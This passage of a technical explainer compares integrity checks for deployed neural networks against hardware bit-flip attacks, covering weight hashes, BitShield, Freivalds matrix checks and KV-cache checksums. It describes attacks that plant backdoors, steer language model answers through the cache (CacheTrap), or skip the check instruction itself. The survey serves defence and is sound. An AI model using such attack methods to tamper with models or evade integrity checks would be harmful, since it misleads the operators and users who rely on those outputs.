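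A test with one token can't use every weight. A language model turns each token into numbers by reading one row of a large table, so a flip in another token's row may not affect the result. In the base version of RoBERTa, one of the two model families in this experiment, the table holds about 31% of the weights. Repeating the test with other random tokens would help little because the table has some 50,000 rows. The damage would still appear whenever a user's text contained the affected token.

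The server would also have to reproduce the device's calculations exactly. Floating-point addition rounds, so otherwise the hashes would differ and untampered devices would fail the comparison.

Speed is the main argument for TrustSeed. On a desktop with an RTX 3090, one TrustSeed test of GPT-2 XL ran 127 times faster than a method that hashes the whole model. Hashing on the GPU removes much of that advantage, and a hash detects every flipped bit in the data it covers.

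## What does a verified-weights guarantee leave out?

A passing check shows that the bytes it read matched the reference value when it read them, subject to the probability that it missed a change. It doesn't cover layers it skipped or bits that flip after it reads them.

The probability that a check misses tampering depends on which bits changed. A pass from RADAR, for example, is good evidence that the sign bits are intact but almost no evidence about the low-order bits.

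The probability that weights which passed a check are bad depends on how common tampering is, as well as on how often the check misses it. Suppose a check misses one tampered model in 256. If one server in 1,000 has tampered weights, then 256 of every 256,000 servers do, and about one of those passes along with all the clean ones, so about one in 256,000 of the passing servers is bad. If half the servers had tampered weights, about one in 257 of the passing servers would be bad.

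### Flips in the program's instructions

A running model is also a program, and its instructions are in the same kind of memory as its weights. Some compilers turn a trained model into a single file that contains both.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, studied 16 compiled model files, mostly image models for ordinary processors. Using Rowhammer on DDR4 memory, they needed an average of 1.4 bit flips in the instructions to reduce a model to guessing. The published weight attacks they compare this with need 12 to 24. Their attacker knew the model's structure but none of its weights, and storing the weights as 8-bit integers gave no protection. A hash check of the weights would miss this attack because it changes only the instructions.

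Bit flips in a program's instructions can also disable the check itself. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *BITSHIELD* that even a sound checksum comparison gives no protection if a flip makes the program skip it.

Hashing the instructions is easy because, like the weights, they don't change. But some instruction then has to compare the hash with its reference value, and an attacker can target that instruction.

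### How BitShield ties the check to the computation

BitShield gets around this by feeding the checksum of the instructions into a calculation instead of only comparing it:

1. For each input, the program calculates how strongly the last layer would have to change to turn the model's answer into a pure guess. Tampering tends to push this number outside its normal range, which the operator measures beforehand on the training data and widens a little.
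2. The program scrambles the values that go into this calculation by XORing them with the correct checksum of its own instructions, which the compiler has stored.
3. It then computes the checksum afresh and XORs the values with that. If the two checksums agree, they cancel and the values are back to normal.
4. Before every layer, an ordinary comparison of the two checksums crashes the program if they differ.

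XORing the value 12 (00001100) with the correct checksum, 01010101, gives 01011001, or 89. A second XOR, with a freshly computed checksum, restores 12 if the two checksums match. If a flipped instruction changes the fresh checksum to 11000110, the result is 10011111, or −97. If an attacker skips the second XOR, the value stays at 89. In both cases the calculation goes wrong, which probably triggers an alarm. The compiler also spreads the first XOR over many instructions, so removing it would take many flips in the right places.

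Chen and colleagues simulated Rowhammer attacks on ten compiled image classifiers, assuming the attackers knew the defence. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without causing an alarm or a crash.

| | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on weights | 96.24% | 7.48% |
| Attacks on instructions | 100% | 0% |

The paper's mitigation rate of 92.52% for the first row is 100 minus 7.48, so it counts as mitigated the few attacks that would have failed anyway. The relative drop is almost the same, at 92.2%. The zero in the second row covers 5,000 attacks. BitShield caught about half of them while the program ran. In nearly all the others, the attacker found no usable bit in the simulated memory, so the result depends partly on how rare weak memory cells are. The defence slowed the models by 2.47% on average and by 8.22%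 in the worst case, a classifier whose 1,000 categories require a larger last layer.

BitShield checks the weights through the model's behaviour, so it doesn't replace a hash of them. When attackers avoided up to 90% of the weight bits that most affect the check, 15% of their attacks succeeded. The program that calls the model must compare the number the check produces with its normal range, so that program needs protection too. Chen and colleagues tested only classifiers but expect the method to extend to other networks.

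### Scale factors and other small tensors

A quantised model's weights depend on its scale factors as well as its stored integers. With a scale factor of 0.02, the integers 12, −7, 30 and 5 stand for 0.24, −0.14, 0.60 and 0.10. Flipping one exponent bit of the scale factor can change it to 0.08, and the same integers then stand for 0.96, −0.56, 2.40 and 0.40. A hash that covers only the integers still matches.

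One scale factor may apply to a block of weights, a channel or a whole tensor, which makes it an efficient target. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, planted backdoors in quantised vision transformers, a type of image model, by flipping bits in scale factors. With 50 flips, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time on all five architectures. This was 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack needed. The flips were also at least 4 kilobytes apart, as Rowhammer requires.

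A check can also leave out biases and normalisation weights, which quantised models usually keep in higher precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* presents an attack, CoarseHammer, that flips any bits it can reach in these tensors. When the researchers could place flips freely, it reduced each of ten models, four of them language models, to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, and successful runs took a median of at most 24 flips. In the six image and audio classifiers, the 8-bit tensors held 90.3 to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so a check limited to those tensors can cover nearly the whole model and still leave it open to this attack.

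An operator can protect scale factors, biases and normalisation weights with little overhead by hashing everything the model file supplies for the calculation. The KV cache is harder to cover because the server produces it while running, so no reference value can exist beforehand.

### Flips in the KV cache

The KV cache holds the intermediate values that a language model has already computed for a piece of text. When many requests begin with the same instructions, vLLM shares one copy of these values among them, stored in blocks of 16 tokens. A bit flip in a shared block affects every later request that reads it, but a check of the weights still passes.

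*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* reports how a single bit flip in the cache affects Qwen3-8B. The researchers injected flips in software, 150 at each of the 16 bit positions of a BF16 number. At 13 positions (the sign, the seven fraction bits and the lower five exponent bits), the text stayed fluent in all but one of 1,950 trials, but 20 to 50% of the answers changed. Only flips in the three highest exponent bits regularly produced gibberish. Requests that began with different text were unaffected, and the damage showed no sign of fading over 100 later requests.

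A changed answer can still be correct, so *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) counts how many correct answers became wrong. The table gives the results for a flip in the highest fraction (mantissa) bit, scaled to 1,000 answers that were correct before the flip.

| Task | Answers changed | Answers now wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (MBPP+) | 130 | 3 | 2.3% |
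| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 640 | 38 | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 5 | 3 | 59% |

The flip spoiled about three answers in 1,000 on both trivia and programming, although the last column makes trivia look far more vulnerable. Trivia answers are short and rarely change, whereas a program can change in many ways and still work. The programming figure is based on only four problems that ever went wrong. The trivia figure includes some harmless rewordings counted as errors, and Yamamoto and Matsuura put it at 47% by their own reading. On MMLU-Pro, changing which requests the server processed together made 15 answers in 1,000 wrong, so part of the flip's damage is no worse than ordinary noise.

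In a fourth test, the shared instructions told the model to refuse medical questions. Eleven of the 30 flips made it add a medical claim after refusing, but only on two of the questions.

Monitoring the model's answers would not reveal the damage, because a spoiled answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Nearly all the harm fell on questions that the undamaged model sometimes gets wrong when sampled several times. On trivia, these questions were 11% of the total and accounted for all of the harm.

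The proposed defence instead hashes each cached block with SHA-256 when the server finishes it and again at every reuse. If the two hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. This caught all 120 injected flips, with no false alarms in 3,000 fault-free requests. A flip between the check and the use can still corrupt one batch of answers.

The check did not slow generation, but the test machine served one request at a time, and its processor and graphics chip share one memory. With a separate graphics card, each block of about 2.25 mebibytes must be copied to the processor for hashing. Shared instructions of 4,000 tokens fill 250 blocks, or about 590 megabytes. Copying them takes about 18 milliseconds, and hashing them on an ordinary processor, at 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, takes another 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for every request. Hashing them on the graphics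 card at 65 gigabytes per second would take about 9 milliseconds.

Nobody has yet corrupted a shared block with a real Rowhammer attack. vLLM's maintainers declined the researchers' patch because they consider the threat implausible in current deployments.

An attack on a single request's own cache is more developed. *CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) flips one bit in the values stored for the last token of the prompt to steer the model to an answer the attacker chooses. This worked nearly every time on five language models, and Yamamoto and Matsuura report that the attack included a physical flip on an RTX A6000. The evidence disappears when the request ends. The block checksum doesn't cover this case, because the server compares digests only when a new request reuses a block, while the model reads the current request's cache at every token. A hardware MAC with a version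 number for each write, as in MGX, would cover both kinds of cache.

### Wrong arithmetic on correct weights

A chip can also multiply correct numbers and get a wrong result. A fixed test input like LM-Fix's can reveal a permanently broken circuit, but a brief fault during a user's request will be gone by the time the test runs.

Verifying the calculation itself sounds as expensive as doing it twice, but matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, has a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the chip returns C as the product of a weight matrix W and an input matrix X. The checker picks a secret random vector r and compares

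W·(X·r) with C·r

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The comparison takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications.

Let W have rows (12, −7) and (30, 5), and X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct product WX has rows (−9, −4) and (45, 80). With r = (1, 2), both sides of the comparison give (−17, 205). If a fault changes the 45 to 173, the right side becomes (−17, 333) and the check fails.

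The vector r has to be random because if it is known, the errors that the check will miss are predictable. With r = (1, 1), the check adds up each row, so errors of +128 and −128 in the same row cancel, as they do in a plain checksum. If each entry of r is equally likely to be any of q whole numbers, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/q.

This form of the check doesn't detect corrupted weights. If a bit flip has turned the 12 into −116 in memory, the chip and the checker both use −116, so both sides of the check equal (−657, 205). Multiplying by the random vector on the left instead fixes this. The operator chooses a secret s = (1, 2), computes s·W = (72, 3) from the clean weights and keeps the result in trusted storage. At run time the checker compares (72, 3)·X with s·C. Both are (81, 156) for the clean model, but with the damaged weight s·C becomes (−47, −100). This check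 covers both the weights and the arithmetic, and it needs one stored row per matrix.

Floating-point numbers complicate matters because honest results also differ slightly through rounding. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, draw r from a normal distribution and accept differences up to a tolerance ε. If the largest error in any row of the product has size σ, a wrong result passes one test with probability

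2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance passes about 8% of the time, and three independent tests reduce that to 0.05%. An error as large as the tolerance passes 68% of the time, so the method lets small errors through by design.

The shortcut works only for linear steps. Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, also needs exponentials. To check those, Chen and colleagues use the rule that e^a × e^b = e^(a+b). The checker multiplies the returned exponentials together, takes one logarithm and compares it with the sum of the inputs. This alone would miss errors that cancel, such as one output doubled and another halved, so the checker first raises each output to a secret whole-number power.

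The checker runs in a protected virtual machine and treats the graphics card as untrusted. With 6,000-token prompts, the first token arrived 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than with an earlier design that computed the exponentials on the processor. The checker still has to copy large matrices back from the card for every prompt, so it adds much more overhead than hashing the weights every few minutes.

### Tampering before the reference value exists

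A check can't detect tampering that happened before its reference value was computed, so a backdoor planted during training will pass every time. Research on bit-flip attacks normally assumes that no such tampering took place. The CoarseHammer paper, for example, assumes that the owner trained the model securely or got it from a trusted source.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) inserts a backdoor into a full-precision image classifier by flipping a single bit while the model is deployed, with success rates of up to 99.9%. A hash of all the weights would detect that flip at the next check. If an insider flipped the same bit before the publisher signed the model, the same backdoored weights would pass the check, because the signed hash would have been computed from them. Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the backdoor either.

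A matching hash ties the running weights to whatever tests and training records exist for the signed version, but it can't make up for tests or records that are missing or poor.

### Which check covers which fault

The table's entries hold if the hash covers all the integer weights in main memory and the matrix check uses rows computed from clean weights. "Partly" means that the check catches the fault only if the fault has a large enough effect or lasts long enough.

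| Where the fault is | Hash of the weights | MAC on every memory read | Checksum of cached blocks | Fixed test input | Random matrix check | BitShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in main memory | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Scale factors, biases, normalisation weights | If included | Yes | No | Partly | If included | Untested |
| Program instructions | No | If in protected memory | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, in simulation |
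| Shared KV-cache blocks | No | Yes | Yes | No | If the checker has its own copy | Untested |
| A single request's KV cache | No | Yes | No | No | If the checker has its own copy | Untested |
| Weights in the on-chip cache | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Untested |
| Arithmetic | No | No | No | Lasting faults only | Yes, above the tolerance | Untested |
| Weights altered before the reference was made | No | No | No | No | No | No |
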